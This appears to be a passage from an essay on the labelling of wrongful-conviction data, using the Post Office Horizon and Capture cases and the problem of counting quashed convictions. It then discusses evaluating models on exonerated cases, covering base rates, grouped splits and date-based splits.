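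The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which took effect on 24 May 2024, quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions. The conditions covered the date and type of offence, the person's work for the Post Office, the link between that work and the alleged offence, and whether the branch used Horizon. None concerned whether the person had taken any money. Chalk and Hollinrake (2024), the two ministers responsible, wrote in *Update on Post Office Convictions Legislation* that applying the criteria would require no discretion or subjective judgment. They also wrote that the law would probably clear some guilty people, and called this "a price worth paying" to clear many innocent ones.

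That is a defensible choice for a government, since the alternative was to leave innocent people waiting years for individual appeals. But it means that the new "not guilty" entries contain an unknown number of errors. Compensation records might help to find them, because claimants must sign a statement that they did not commit the crime, and a false statement may be fraud. A signature is weak evidence of innocence, though, because a guilty person could gain £600,000 by signing.

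Matching can be hard even for a government with access to police and court files. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) reports that it initially received 944 records, 40 of which lacked details needed to trace a conviction, such as a full name or date of birth. By 16 May 2025 it had found 605 people with at least one quashed conviction, and 2,157 quashed convictions between them. A dataset with one label per person would need 605 changes, while one with a label per conviction would need 2,157.

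Official totals can also be misleading. A minister told a House of Commons committee that 1,002 people were eligible under the Act, but the committee's chair said that 611 people had a quashed conviction. The Ministry's earlier figures gave nearly the same total, 992, for everyone it was considering, so the 1,002 probably includes people whose convictions still stand. Relabelling all 1,002 could introduce nearly 400 unsupported corrections. But David Enright, a witness before the committee, said that the government didn't know how many people the Act covered and was missing some.

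Scotland's own Act requires the convicting court to record that the Act quashed the conviction, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation*. This helps correct labels because researchers can distinguish these cases from ones in which judges examined the evidence. By February 2026 the Scottish Government had assessed 100 cases and identified 64 quashed convictions. The other 35 convictions all failed the same one of the Act's five conditions.

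Rules that clear a group can also leave out people with similar claims. The Ministry of Justice excluded 19 people because the Court of Appeal had already considered their cases. The Act doesn't cover convictions that relied on Capture, the software some branches used before Horizon. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office 'Capture' conviction referred by CCRC* describes the case of Narinder Aujla, who was jailed for four months in 1998 over £10,000 missing from his branch's accounts. An independent investigation later found it reasonably likely that Capture could create such shortfalls.

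Capture cases go to the Court of Appeal one at a time. The Post Office has opposed appeals on the grounds that other evidence exists, while an advisory board considers the convictions unsafe (Flinders, 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*). If that evidence exists, reviewing each case separately will produce more accurate labels than a statute would, but correcting them will take many more years.

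### Keeping exonerations as a test set

Exonerated cases may be more useful for testing a model than for training it. A test with the three safeguards from the previous section would measure how often a model flags convictions as doubtful when the defendant was later cleared. The test doesn't require the false conviction rate, the detection probability or a complete list of errors.

Suppose a model flags 50 of 100 exonerees' convictions as doubtful and 5 of 100 sound ones. With so few cases, the true share for exonerees could be between about 40% and 60%. The result would still show that the model separates the two groups, but not how many of the convictions it flags elsewhere are false. Among 10,000 convictions, it would flag about 50 innocent people and 495 guilty ones if 1% of the convictions were false, or 5 innocent people and about 500 guilty ones if 0.1% were. Either way, most of the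 flagged convictions would be sound, so a flag would only be a reason to review the case.

All the cases from one group exoneration should be in either the training data or the test, and the results should count them as a single source of error. If half of the Watts cases were in each, a model could score well on them by recognising the officer or the setting. In a test of 376 exonerees that included all 188 Watts defendants, a model that flagged only Watts's arrests would find half of the false convictions.

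A researcher could also divide the data by date, training a model on verdicts and exonerations known by the end of 2015 and testing it on convictions that courts overturned later. This keeps later corrections out of the training data. It doesn't work for a language model whose pretraining data includes news about the later cases.

A good score would still apply only to the kinds of false conviction that come to light. Someone found new evidence for every exonerated person in the test, and those cases may differ from the ones where nobody ever does. A low score would be easier to interpret, because if a model can't tell exonerated people from guilty ones, there is little reason to trust it with claims of innocence that nobody has investigated.
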